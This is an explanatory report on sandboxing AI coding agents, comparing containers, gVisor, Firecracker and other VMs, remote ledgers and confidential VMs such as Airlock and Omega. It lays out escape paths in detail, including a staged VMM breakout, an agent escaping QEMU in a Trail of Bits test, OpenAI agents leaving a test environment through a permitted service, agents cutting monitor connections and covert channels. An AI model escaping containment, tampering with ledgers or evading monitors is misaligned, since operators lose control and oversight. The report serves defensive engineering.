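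Configuring containers securely is also difficult. While developing the benchmark, the researchers found that models had escaped by four unintended routes. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* presents one of these as a sign of how easily gaps appear even when security specialists design the containers. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume that ordinary Docker isolation is insufficient. They also cite guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends, at minimum, running the container inside a virtual machine.

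### A second kernel in an ordinary program

gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, protects the host's kernel by keeping the agent's programs from using it directly. Its central component, the Sentry, is a reimplementation of much of Linux that runs as an ordinary program. A request from the agent passes through it as follows.

1. A program in the sandbox makes a system call, for example to read a file.
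2. gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel carries it out and passes it to the Sentry.
3. The Sentry handles the call with its own code. If a program asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and has nothing to ask the host.
4. If the request involves a file on the host, the Sentry relies on a separate process called the Gofer, which gives it access only to what the operator has allowed.
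5. The Sentry returns the result to the program.

The gVisor developers describe a program confined by the usual kernel protections as "only one system call away from host compromise". They argue that a system-call filter has to fit the program it restricts, and that a filter broad enough for most programs exposes most of the kernel. This is especially a problem for a coding agent, which may need to run almost any build tool.

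With gVisor, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then exploit the host's kernel through the few calls the Sentry can make. Those calls cannot create network connections unless the operator turns on host networking, but they can usually open files in the directories the operator has allowed, because a setting called directfs is on by default. The Sentry and Linux share no code, so a flaw in one is unlikely to exist in the other. The Sentry is also written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel attacks.

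GhostLock shows how the two layers work together. A sandboxed program that coordinates its threads uses the Sentry's version of the faulty host feature, so it cannot trigger the flaw directly. But the Sentry sometimes uses the host's version for its own work, so an attacker who had already taken over the Sentry might be able to reach the flaw.

gVisor also reduces the harm from some configuration mistakes. If an operator gives the agent too many capabilities, the agent can use them to change the sandbox's clock or kernel settings, but not the host's. It does not help if the operator mounts the ledger read-write, because gVisor deliberately lets programs write to the files they have been given. An agent that can control the container manager could still ask it to start an ordinary container without gVisor. A broker that accepts a bad refund will also accept it from a gVisor sandbox.

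Some risks from shared hardware also remain. Programs in the sandbox run directly on the processor, so gVisor relies on the host to prevent attacks that infer secrets from the processor's behaviour. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for a hosted version of gVisor, adds that gVisor does not protect against every flaw in NVIDIA's graphics drivers, which matters if the agent needs a graphics processor.

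Using a second implementation of Linux also has a practical drawback, because programs cannot use kernel features that the Sentry lacks. The company would therefore need to test the billing agent's build tools before relying on gVisor.

SandboxEscapeBench tested standard containers, so it provides no escape rate for gVisor. A virtual machine also gives the agent a separate kernel, and gVisor's developers do not claim that gVisor is safer. They say the comparison depends largely on how much of the host's code each exposes.

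## Virtual machines and microVMs

Unlike gVisor, a virtual machine runs a real Linux kernel and relies on the processor to confine it. If the billing agent takes over that kernel, it controls everything inside the virtual machine, but it still has to break out to reach a refund ledger stored on the host.

### How a hypervisor separates two kernels

A hypervisor is software that creates virtual machines and divides the real computer's processor time and memory among them. The real computer is the host, and the system inside a virtual machine is the guest. On Linux the usual hypervisor is KVM, which is part of the host's kernel. KVM works with a virtual machine monitor (VMM), an ordinary program on the host that simulates the guest's disk, network card and other devices. QEMU is a widely used VMM.

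When a program in the guest makes a system call, the guest's own kernel handles it. A kernel normally needs full control of the processor, but modern processors have a guest mode that lets it run at nearly full speed without that control. If the guest kernel attempts an operation reserved for the host, the processor pauses the guest and returns control to KVM.

The processor also isolates the guest's memory by translating each address twice. The guest's kernel controls the first translation, from the addresses its programs use to addresses in the guest's memory. The hypervisor controls the second, from those addresses to the computer's physical memory. The second translation has no entry for the memory of a broker on the host, so the guest has no address it could use to read or change that memory.

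With a separate kernel, the operator no longer has to trade off a strict system-call filter against the ability to run programs that need the blocked calls. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 system calls. A guest kernel can offer all of them because the design assumes that the guest kernel is hostile. AWS, the Amazon cloud division where the researchers worked, stated in *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025) that it does not consider containers a security boundary and does not use them to separate customers.

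*SideKernel* (2026) presents a sandbox of this kind for coding agents on Macs. It treats containers as weaker than small virtual machines but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, because that depends on the threat.

### From the guest to the host

A virtual machine with no connection to the outside would be useless to a coding agent. Each connection is also a possible way out.

| What the guest can reach | What handles it on the host | What could go wrong |
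|---|---|---|
| Simulated devices | The VMM | A flaw lets the guest run code in the VMM's process |
| Virtual processors and memory | KVM | A flaw gives the guest control of the host's kernel |
| Network | The host kernel's network code, and any proxy | A flaw exposes the host, or a permitted connection leads to something sensitive |
| Shared folder | File-sharing software and the host's file system | The agent changes a file that the operator did not mean to share |

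*Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) describes what happens when a guest uses a simulated device. KVM intercepts the request, stops the virtual processor and passes control to the VMM. The VMM does what the real device would do, updates what the guest sees and returns control to KVM, which restarts the virtual processor. The VMM therefore has to process whatever data the guest sends, including data that no genuine driver would produce.

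An attack on the refund ledger through this route would have several stages.

1. The agent becomes root in the guest. Some products grant this from the start. Otherwise the agent may need a flaw in the guest's kernel, and according to iTnews' *Low-privileged accounts on unpatched systems as good as root* (2026), OpenAI now advises treating an ordinary account on an unpatched system as equivalent to root for a well-resourced attacker.
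2. It uses root's powers to take over the guest's kernel and send malformed requests to a device.
3. A flaw in the VMM lets it run code in the VMM's process on the host.
4. If that process may write to the ledger, the agent can now mark refund 31 as unspent. If the host restricts the process, the agent needs another flaw to get past the restrictions.

A flaw in KVM or in the host's network code can let an attacker skip the last two stages, because that code already runs in the host's kernel.

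### Firecracker and Kata Containers

QEMU can simulate more than 40 devices, including sound cards and USB controllers. This helps people who run many kinds of operating system, but a billing agent that edits code and runs tests needs very few of these devices. A microVM is a virtual machine that leaves most of them out, so an attacker cannot exploit flaws in the code that would have simulated them.

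Firecracker is the VMM that AWS built for Lambda and Fargate, which run customers' programs without requiring customers to manage a server. According to *SideKernel*, the agent-hosting companies E2B and Vercel also use it. The version that Agache and colleagues describe gave the guest a network card, disks, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It left out graphics, sound, USB, the PCI bus and a normal PC's start-up software. It could not boot Windows or move a running virtual machine to another host.

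Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with QEMU's 1.4 million. Its disk device took about 1,400 lines. Firecracker's developers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Firecracker's own code is only part of what must work correctly, though, because KVM adds another 120,000 lines and Firecracker relies on the host's Linux kernel for disk access, networking and scheduling. Agache and colleagues accepted the need to trust this additional code so they could use components that engineers had tested for decades.

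Firecracker gives the guest a virtual disk but no shared folders, which matters particularly for coding agents. The guest's kernel keeps track of files and directories, while the host only reads and writes blocks of data, so the guest cannot attack the host's much more complex file-system code through a shared folder. However, somebody has to copy the workspace in and the results out.

Firecracker also limits the damage if an attacker takes over the VMM. According to *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020), a companion program called the jailer starts first, sets up the parts that need root privileges, gives up those privileges and then launches Firecracker as an unprivileged process. That process can access only a directory that holds little more than its own program and the files for one virtual machine. In the 2020 version, it could make only 24 kinds of system call, plus a short list of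 device commands. An attacker who reached this process would find no ledger there and have few ways to attack the host's kernel.

The jailer protects only operators who use it, and Firecracker's documentation recommends it for production. In *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), AWS reported a flaw in the jailer that could, in some circumstances, let someone with access to its folder overwrite files elsewhere on the host. AWS's own services blocked that access.

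Firecracker has also gained features since 2020, including an option to connect devices through PCI, which may make disks and networking faster. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes a flaw in this option that might have let a root user in the guest run code on the host, if other conditions held. Operators who had kept the simpler default connection were unaffected. Both flaws have fixes, but turning on a feature still exposes the operator to any remaining flaws in its code.

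Kata Containers runs an ordinary container image inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Developers can keep their usual container tools, and an attack on that kernel reaches only the guest. Agache and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Kata was based on QEMU, and Firecracker's documentation lists Kata among the systems that can use Firecracker instead. Operators need to check which VMM their Kata installation uses, because the choice determines how much device code the agent can attack.

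Fedora Magazine describes a similar arrangement in which one extra option makes the container tool Podman run each container as a microVM. In its Claude Code example, the microVM mounts the project folder from the host and keeps the agent's login details in a storage volume. The agent can access both, so the microVM's separate kernel does not protect them from the agent.

### What Docker Sandboxes pass through

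Docker Sandboxes run each agent in a microVM, but a direct mount still lets the agent edit the host's copy of the workspace. If the company left the refund ledger in that folder, the agent could change it even if the hypervisor worked correctly. Docker also offers a mode with no host workspace, in which the agent's files stay inside the virtual machine until the user deletes it.

Local tool servers are a less visible connection to the host. Docker runs them there, and the agent calls them through a gateway. The agent's container manager is inside the microVM, but a local tool server that starts a container uses the host's manager. Docker therefore tells users to treat these servers as trusted parts of the host.

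Suppose a developer registers a local tool server that can edit the company's billing database, which contains the ledger. The agent can ask the server to change the entry for refund 31 without attacking the virtual machine. Moving the server into a second virtual machine would protect the host from flaws in the server, but the agent could still make the same request. To prevent this, the company has to remove the server's permission to edit the ledger or have the broker check each request.

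Docker can also share a folder of stored skills among several sandboxes. An agent with write access can alter a script that another agent later runs, even if the second agent has read-only access. Docker acknowledges that this puts the sandboxes in one trust domain. Its security page describes the default access as read-only in one place and read-write in another, so users should set it explicitly. A sandbox can also put text on the host's clipboard, which the user might paste into a terminal.

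A virtual machine also needs limits on its network access. Vercel argues that an agent does not have to break out of the machine if the operator has overlooked one network path. Docker blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them, but some default rules cover whole families of services, such as every address under googleapis.com. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* explains that Vercel's sandbox runs its firewall on the host, outside the microVM. An agent with root access in the guest therefore cannot simply switch it off, as it could with a firewall inside the guest.

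### Snapshots and clones

A snapshot of a Lambda microVM contains the memory of running programs, the disk, and open files and network connections, according to AWS's *Working with snapshots*. Starting many machines from one snapshot, known as cloning, saves an operator from installing and starting the same software each time.

Starting every task from a clone of a clean snapshot can improve security, because malicious software left in the guest by one task is gone before the next begins. Anything the agent wrote to a shared folder remains, however. The approval ledger should be kept outside the snapshot, since restoring an old copy could make a used approval look unused.

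The snapshot copies secrets along with everything else. If the billing company saves the machine after the agent's software has loaded an access token, the token is in the snapshot file and in every clone. Revoking it for one clone then revokes it for all of them. The company should take the snapshot before the software loads a token, then give each clone its own short-lived token.

*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) examines a subtler problem with random numbers. Programs generate random-looking values from an internal state. Two clones start with the same state, so they can generate the same values. Commey's broker rejects a request that reuses a random number. Two cloned agents might choose the same number, and if the broker keeps one replay log for both, it would mistake the second request for a copy of the first. Worse, both clones might generate the same secret key.

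The usual remedy is to signal to the guest that it has just resumed. According to Firecracker's documentation, the VMM writes a new 16-byte random identifier into the guest's memory and notifies its kernel, which mixes the identifier into its random state. Linux has supported this since version 5.18 on some systems and 6.10 on others. The signal does not replace values that a program created before the snapshot. AWS warns that all clones share any such identifiers and secrets, so programs must generate them after the machine resumes. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* also proposes letting programs mark sensitive memory, which the system would erase when suspending the machine.

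### The Trail of Bits test

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, August 2026) reports a test of whether an AI agent could escape from an ordinary virtual machine. Dinaburg works at the security company Trail of Bits and had early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The target was a QEMU/KVM machine on Dinaburg's own Linux computer. The agent had to read a file on the host, and Dinaburg updated the software after each success.

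| Software on the host | Flaws the agent used | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Missing some recent updates | A publicly known flaw | Counted as an escape, but the host crashed |
| All kernel updates from Debian 12 | Flaws that upstream developers had fixed but Debian 12 had not | Escape |
| QEMU and its libraries rebuilt from the latest source, with fewer features | Three previously unknown flaws, and one whose fix had not reached Debian 12 | Escape |

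Dinaburg counts three escapes. CyberInsider notes that the first attempt did not finish cleanly, although Dinaburg had no doubt that the agent could have fixed it. The agent worked for about 12 hours with little guidance.

tl;dr sec's *#344* reports that Firecracker was the only environment the agent failed to escape. The agent still crashed the host through kernel flaws that already had upstream fixes. In a passage that a reader quotes on Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), Dinaburg calls Firecracker a "substantially harder target" but adds that the agent might have succeeded with more time.

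These results come from one computer, so they can't establish an escape rate. The computer ran an older Linux distribution, and Dinaburg had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent tried to exploit that setting and failed, so the setting does not explain the escapes. A more important difference from normal use is that the agent's software ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine. Dinaburg arranged this because failed attempts could crash the machine, and he restarted the computer when they did. An agent running entirely inside the guest would have lost its session in each crash, and its operator might have noticed.

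The third escape is still hard to dismiss, because Dinaburg had installed the latest QEMU and removed features he did not need. One of the flaws was in a feature that only Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 needed, according to a QEMU maintainer quoted by another reader on Schneier on Security. Linux guests did not benefit from that feature. Fedora Magazine advises running dangerous software in a full virtual machine instead of a microVM, but this evidence suggests that a full virtual machine can be the weaker choice if its extra devices expose more code.

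### A Firecracker escape and the speed of patching

Researchers escaped from Firecracker two months later. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai found the flaw, PwnEscape, during a contest in which Vercel offered up to $1 million for attacks on its sandbox. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* explains that the flaw was in the host kernel's network code, not in Firecracker or KVM. Firecracker's designers had removed most devices, but guests still needed a network card, and the host's kernel still had to process their packets.

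The researchers read some of the host's memory on Vercel's production systems but took full control only of laboratory machines, according to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*. They found the flaw in three days with less than $700 of AI use, although people directed the work and checked the results. In the Firecracker demonstration, Yibelo ran the VMM as root and without the jailer, contrary to the recommended setup. The jailer would have restricted code running in the VMM's process, but it is less certain to stop an attacker who can alter the host kernel's memory, because that kernel enforces the jail.

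AWS said that PwnEscape did not affect its own services. Other operators depended on how quickly their Linux distribution released a fix. The main Linux project adopted a fix on October 14, 2026, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. At the end of the month, iTnews found that Ubuntu and SUSE were still working on theirs. During that delay, the published fix can help an attacker find the flaw. Dinaburg's agent had already built one of its escapes partly from a fix that nobody had labelled as a security fix. Dinaburg now considers a distribution with rapid updates a requirement.

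The operator has to update the host's kernel and restart the host, which interrupts every virtual machine on it. Installing the fix inside the guest does not help. AWS applied such updates in 2020 by replacing each host with a newly built one and then checking that the update had reached every machine. The billing company can do the same on a small scale if its agent hosts hold nothing it needs to keep.

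Dinaburg also recommends removing unneeded devices, restricting network access and credentials, limiting how long an agent runs, and monitoring it. A sudden host crash should be treated as a possible attack, since both QEMU and Firecracker hosts crashed during the test. Because an agent that escapes can reach whatever the host stores, the payment key and the refund ledger should be on a different computer.

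## Remote services and confidential virtual machines

An agent that escapes from its virtual machine can change whatever the host stores, but it cannot directly change a refund ledger on a computer that the host does not control. Vendors call many arrangements "remote", but only some of them provide this protection. Some run the agent on a provider's machine, which separates it from the user's own computer. Others store protected state, such as the ledger, on a machine that the agent's host cannot administer, which prevents the agent from changing that state directly.

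### Moving the agent and moving the ledger

Several AI companies now run agents for their customers. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service in which the customer defines the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the agent. A destructive command then damages a sandbox instead of an employee's laptop. Code that the employee downloads from the agent and runs can still damage the laptop.

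Suppose the billing company rents a cloud machine and installs the agent, the broker and the ledger on it. The broker has paid refund 31, and the ledger shows the approval as used. The agent then breaks out of its sandbox and takes over the whole machine. The employee's laptop is unaffected, but the agent can mark approval 31 as unused and have the broker pay another $500.

If the broker and the ledger run on a second machine, the agent can only send them requests. Even an agent that fully controls its own machine can't reuse approval 31, because the broker will reject the request. The table shows what the agent can reach after taking over the machine it runs on.

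| Where the agent runs | Where the ledger is | User's computer | Refund ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's computer | User's computer | Exposed | Exposed |
| Provider's machine | The same machine | Protected | Exposed |
| User's computer | Separate machine | Exposed | Protected |
| Provider's machine | Separate machine | Protected | Protected |

The broker, the policy and enforcement all have to move off the agent's host along with the ledger. If the broker stayed, the agent could copy the payment key from the broker's memory and make payments without consulting the ledger. The policy has to move because the broker enforces whatever limit it reads there. Enforcement has to move because a harness on the agent's host could ignore a remote decision, as it could in aiAuthZ's default mode.

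### The service's interface, keys and administrators

With the ledger on another machine, its safety depends on which requests the service accepts, who can log in and who can administer it.

The company should assume that an agent in control of its host can send the service any message, including ones that no normal program would produce. A broker that can only report an approval's status or use it up limits what an attacker can do. A general database login would restore the write access that the move was supposed to remove. The service should also ignore claims from the agent's host, such as a claim that an employee has approved a refund.

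An agent can escape its environment through a flaw in a service it is allowed to use. OpenAI reported that in July 2026 its agents used a flaw in a permitted internal software-package service to get out of a test environment and into another company's systems.

OpenAI distinguishes between tool servers that connect from the customer's environment and remote ones that connect from OpenAI's service. A firewall around the customer's sandbox does not restrict the remote servers, so they also need limits on what they can do.

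The agent's host needs a key to log in to the ledger service. TechInformed summarises guidance that recommends mutual TLS, in which both machines prove their identity with certificates. The guidance also recommends a registry of known agents and keys, so that a service can refuse any not listed. These checks block unknown agents and machines, but an agent that has taken over a registered machine passes them. The host's key should therefore let it use up an approval but never create or reset one. Approvals should come from the employee's device, using a different key.

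A remote service can also cut off a compromised host by revoking its key, even if the owner can no longer control the host. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop doubted whether isolating one machine would contain an agent with access to several connected services. The workshop report called for more attention to revoking credentials and to containing agents by limiting what they are authorized to do.

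An agent may be able to tamper with the ledger through administrator access, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the agent's host and the ledger's machine belong to the same cloud account, and the agent's host stores a key for managing that account. An agent that finds the key can restore an old snapshot of the ledger without contacting the ledger service. The two machines therefore form one trust domain, even though they are separate computers. The company needs different administrator accounts for them, and it should not log in to the ledger's account from the agent's host. It should also restrict the right to restore backups as carefully as the right to edit the ledger.

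### The agencies' practices for control incidents

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US government's cybersecurity agency (CISA). The three agencies note that it may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

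The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instructions from anyone, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. If the billing agent raised its own refund limit to finish its task, that would probably count. The same change would not count if text planted in a customer's complaint caused it, because the agencies treat an attacker's instructions as instructions. The distinction helps investigators find the cause, but the policy needs the same protection in both cases.

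For network access, the agencies advise a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for any access the agent needs. They also tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, and to design controls accordingly. This advice applies to the gateway too, since an agent can attack it.

The practices described in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* include keeping monitors and logs where agents cannot interfere with them, and treating any model output that a monitor reads as a possible attack on the monitor. After an incident, operators should revoke the credentials the agent accessed and rebuild the affected machines from verified copies. Before restarting, they should confirm that the monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown mechanisms work. One suggested check is to replay the incident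 and see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the monitoring advice covers the model, harness, host and network but omits the accounts and access tokens that agents use on other services. This is a reasonable criticism of the list, although the practices do include granting narrow access and revoking it afterwards. In the refund example, the missing evidence would be the payment service's log.

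### When the service does not answer

A remote ledger may stop responding because it has crashed, the network has failed, or the agent has blocked the connection. The company has to decide in advance how to respond. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for failed controls and for monitors that have gone down or been tampered with.

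A sensible rule is to stop actions that are hard to undo. The broker should make no payment until it has confirmed the policy, the approval and the log entry. The billing agent can keep editing its copy of the code and running tests, because the kernel still confines that work and the company can discard the results.

An agent that controls its host can cut the connection to its monitor. If it were allowed to continue with everything after losing contact, it could then work unobserved. If it has to stop, cutting the connection only interrupts its own work.

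Stopping can also do harm, for example when an agent is halfway through repairing a system that people depend on. But continuing without the missing information can be worse. Microsoft's Azure agent shut down a virtual machine after its logging service failed, because it relied on its memory of an earlier case. Handing the task to a person is usually better than letting the agent guess.

Some services could reduce interruptions by issuing permissions that remain valid for a few minutes. During a short outage, the agent could use its last permission to read billing records. But it could also keep using a permission the company had just withdrawn, so this is a poor method for payments.

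If the broker loses contact after sending a payment, it should leave the approval in the prepared state until it learns the outcome.

### Confidential virtual machines and attestation

An ordinary hypervisor can read and change the memory of every virtual machine (VM) it runs. An agent that escapes from one VM and takes over the host may therefore be able to read the payment key in another. In a confidential VM, the processor and a small layer of trusted firmware stop the host from reading or altering the VM's memory and processor state.

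In Arm's version of confidential VMs, which Abdollahi and colleagues describe, the host requests that the firmware assign memory to a VM, and the firmware controls the tables that determine what can access that memory. The host still schedules the VM, so it can delay or stop it. AMD and Intel offer similar features.

This protection keeps outsiders from reading data inside the VM, but it does not restrain an agent already running there. If the billing company put the agent, the broker and the ledger in one confidential VM, the cloud provider could not read the payment key, but an agent that took over the VM's kernel could.

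The company cannot rely on the host to report accurately what is running, so it needs evidence from the processor. Attestation provides this evidence as a signed report on the software a machine started with. Suppose a key service holds the payment key and should release it only to the genuine broker.

1. When the broker's machine is created, the firmware computes a digest of its initial contents, including the kernel and its settings.
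2. The key service sends the machine a new random number.
3. The machine obtains a signed report containing the digest, the random number and a digest of the machine's public encryption key.
4. The key service checks the signature and the number, and compares the software digest with the value it expects.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the payment key so that only this machine can decrypt it.

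The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. Including the public key prevents another machine from using the broker's report to obtain the payment key.

An attestation digest identifies the software, but it does not show that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has taken it over since it started. An attested agent can still follow instructions planted in text it reads. The company also has to get the expected digest from a source it trusts, and that digest changes with each software update.

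### Airlock

Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues presented in November 2026, puts the agent and its supervisor in separate confidential VMs on the same computer. The supervisor checks the agent's requests and carries them out, much as the broker does for refunds. The design adapts NVIDIA's OpenShell and lets existing agents run without changes.

The agent's VM has no usable network card or disk of its own. Its only intended routes out are a message socket and a file system, both leading to the supervisor's VM. Each VM has a policy that identifies the other by the digest of its starting software. The firmware connects them only if the two policies agree, and then stops the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host. Nobody can change these policies once the firmware has accepted them.

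#### Network requests and files

If the billing agent contacted the payment service through Airlock, the request would go through four steps.

1. A small process in the agent's VM intercepts the network call and forwards it to the supervisor.
2. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of web request against the network policy.
3. A program in the supervisor's VM records the connection in a ledger run by an outside service and waits for a receipt.
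4. The supervisor's VM opens the connection through its own network card, and the supervisor replaces the agent's placeholder with the real payment key.

An agent that has taken over its own kernel can kill the intercepting process, but killing it does not give the agent another route to the network. Commey's broker and the aiAuthZ gateway both failed when an agent could bypass them. Airlock uses firmware to block the routes around the supervisor.

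The agent's files stay on a disk that the supervisor's VM controls. That VM checks each file request it receives against policy, and symbolic links cannot lead outside the directory set aside for the agent. Landlock rules inside the agent's VM provide a second check as long as that VM's kernel has not been compromised.

The check is less precise once an attacker controls the agent's kernel. The check's rules depend on which user account made a request, and the kernel supplies that information. A hijacked kernel could presumably present the agent's request as coming from the administrator account, which has different and possibly wider rights. The approval ledger and the policy should therefore stay outside the agent's directory, where no file request can reach them.

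#### The outside ledger

Airlock records the policies in force, the decisions on file requests, the connections the agent opens, and the connections and address lookups that leave the supervisor's VM. For each short period, it writes one entry to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service from Microsoft. Each entry contains a digest of all the records from that period and the records themselves, up to 8 KiB.

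New encrypted web connections wait for the ledger's receipt because they can't be undone once they have left the computer. File requests go ahead immediately, and their records are sent to the ledger every two seconds by default. A ledger outage would block new encrypted connections. The test agent used most of these to call its language model, so it would probably soon have to stop working.

Airlock also writes a heartbeat record every ten seconds when nothing else is happening, so someone watching the outside ledger can tell an idle agent from a recorder that has stopped. If the heartbeats stop, the watcher still has to find out whether the cause is a crash, a network failure or an attack.

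The first record in each chain is the attestation report for the supervisor's VM, which also identifies the key that writes to the ledger. A payment service could use this record to confirm that a request came from an agent under a known supervisor and policy. But the ledger records connections rather than the requests inside them, so two refunds sent over one encrypted connection might appear as a single entry. The company would still need the broker's log of customers and amounts.

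#### What survives a compromise

The guarantees depend on which part an attacker controls.

| Compromised part | What remains protected | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's VM, including its kernel | The supervisor's policy, keys and logs | The agent's data, and any action the policy allows |
| The host and its hypervisor | Both VMs' private memory, and the traffic between them | The ability to delay or stop either VM, and to restore old disk contents |
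| A network route that avoids the supervisor | The user's keys, which stay in the supervisor's VM | A way to send other data out |
| The supervisor's VM | Earlier entries in the outside ledger | The policy, the keys and control over later entries |

An attacker who takes over the supervisor's VM can keep the last few seconds of records of file accesses, unencrypted web requests and address lookups from reaching the outside ledger. Records of new encrypted connections are already there, because each connection had to wait for its record to reach the ledger. The attacker can also delete the local copies of older records. The ledger would still show how many records existed, but not the contents of any that exceeded the size limit.

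These guarantees assume that the processor and its firmware work correctly and that the outside ledger is append-only. They do not cover misuse of permitted services, such as a refund to the wrong customer, so the company still needs the broker's check against the approval record.

#### Prototype and remaining risks

Abdollahi and colleagues had no access to a commercial processor with Arm's confidential-computing feature, so they used an emulator to check that the software worked and measured its speed on a development board that imitates the feature in software. Neither provides the hardware protection that the guarantees rely on, and the experiments did not include attempts to break out, so the case for Airlock's security is based on its design. Moving the design to AMD or Intel processors would require those companies' cooperation.

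The supervisor's VM also contains more trusted code than a small reference monitor should. It runs a full Linux kernel, which by default handles the socket traffic from the agent's VM. PwnEscape, the flaw behind the Firecracker breakout, was in the network code of a host's Linux kernel. A comparable flaw in the supervisor's kernel could give the agent control of its supervisor. The agent has fewer kinds of device to attack than in an ordinary virtual machine, but the remaining ones are important.

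The supervisor's disk still needs separate protection against rollback. Abdollahi and colleagues tried adding ShieldFS, a file system that registers each saved state with an outside service and detects an old copy when the machine opens the disk. It worked on the prototype but ran slowly on the board, which had no encryption hardware.

Covert channels also remain. They pass information through something not meant for communication, such as the timing of an operation. The agent's VM still has to contact the host when it uses certain device settings, and an agent cooperating with a compromised host could send data by encoding it in those contacts or by varying its use of shared hardware. Such channels could leak the company's code, but they would not by themselves let the agent edit the refund ledger or read a payment key that its VM does not contain.

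### Omega

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, December 2025) proposes Omega, a system that puts many agents and their supervisor in one confidential VM. Giving each agent its own confidential VM would be impractical for a large cloud service, because these VMs start slowly and AMD's processors support only about 500 of them on one computer.

AMD's processors can divide a confidential VM into privilege levels and control which memory each level may access. In Omega's design, a small monitor runs at the highest level, the policy engine and audit log at the next, and the agents at the lowest. The agents cannot access storage or the network directly and must go through the level above. Policies can restrict which tools an agent uses, what arguments it supplies and how many times it calls a function.

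Omega also protects the language model by running it on a graphics processor with protected memory, so the cloud provider cannot read the prompts there. In Airlock's tests, the agent sent its prompts to a model hosted by OpenAI. Omega numbers each log entry with a trusted counter to detect rollback, in which someone restores an old copy. Airlock's outside ledger can also reveal rollback, and it keeps copies of the records up to its size limit.

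Omega's attestation covers more of what influences an answer, including the model, the agent's code and the policy. Omega measures the lasting components once and reuses the results, so each later report adds only the user's input, the user's policy and the answer. Bodea and colleagues used an automated prover to show that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system, assuming the hardware reports are sound and the links to the software registry are secure.

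Because the VM is shared, an agent that took over the level above it would reach the policy engine, the audit log and the other agents. Airlock's agents share a VM with their tools, but their supervisor runs its own kernel in a separate VM. Omega assumes that planted text will mislead agents, but that attackers will not take over a component after it has passed attestation. Airlock, by contrast, assumes that the attacker already controls the agent's kernel.

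Omega's prototype ran on real AMD and NVIDIA hardware, but without the privilege levels. Bodea and colleagues estimated that switching between levels would add less than 0.1% to task time. They did not test whether the levels would keep an agent away from the policy engine, a separation the design depends on.

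## What each option costs, and how to choose a combination

Omega's estimate of less than 0.1% covers only processing time. Stronger separation can also need more memory, special hardware and more frequent updates. It also takes up employees' time when they have to answer prompts or work around refusals.

### Start-up, memory and speed

The measurements below come from different machines and workloads, so they are only roughly comparable. Wang and Zheng (*Sandlock*, 2026) timed their own command sandbox and Docker on the same Linux workstation, so only those two start-up times are directly comparable. The container memory figures come from *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), which used a large server. *Caging the Agents* reports gVisor's effect on healthcare agents, and Abdollahi and colleagues tested Airlock on a development board. "Quoted" marks a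 time that Wang and Zheng list but did not measure. Entries without a date are general estimates.

| Option | Start-up | Memory per agent | Slowdown of file and network work | Hardware and upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox | 6 ms (May 2026) | Very little extra | None measurable for the database Redis; 0.035 ms per message with rules for specific hosts (May 2026) | Ordinary computer; kernel updates |
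| Container | About 260 ms (May 2026) | 50 MB idle, 200 MB at peak (January 2026) | Redis handled 24% fewer requests (May 2026) | Ordinary computer; kernel and image updates |
| gVisor | About 200 ms, quoted (May 2026) | A container's, plus the Sentry's | 2–5 ms per new connection; sequential reads 20–40% slower (March 2026) | Ordinary computer; gVisor and kernel updates; compatibility tests |
| MicroVM | About 100 ms, quoted (May 2026) | The agent's, plus a second kernel's | Depends on the devices and the workload | Processor with virtualization; updates to host, VMM and guest |
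| Full VM | Usually several seconds or more | The agent's, plus a whole operating system's | Depends on the devices and the workload | As for a microVM, with more device code to update |
| Remote service | None if already running | None on the agent's machine | One network trip per request; median of 213 ms for Azure's ledger (November 2026) | A second machine with separate administrators |
| Confidential VM | Slower than an ordinary VM | 3 GB for Airlock's two VMs (November 2026) | In Airlock, most file work up to 14% slower and bulk transfers to the supervisor 51–70% slower (November 2026) | Processor with the feature; a new expected digest after each update |

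Firecracker may take longer to start than the table suggests, since *Tracekit Box* (2026) puts its start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds. Start-up time matters mainly if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. For two hundred commands, starting Docker containers would then take about 53 seconds, compared with just over one second for Sandlock. If one Docker container lasts for the whole session, start-up adds only about a quarter of a second.

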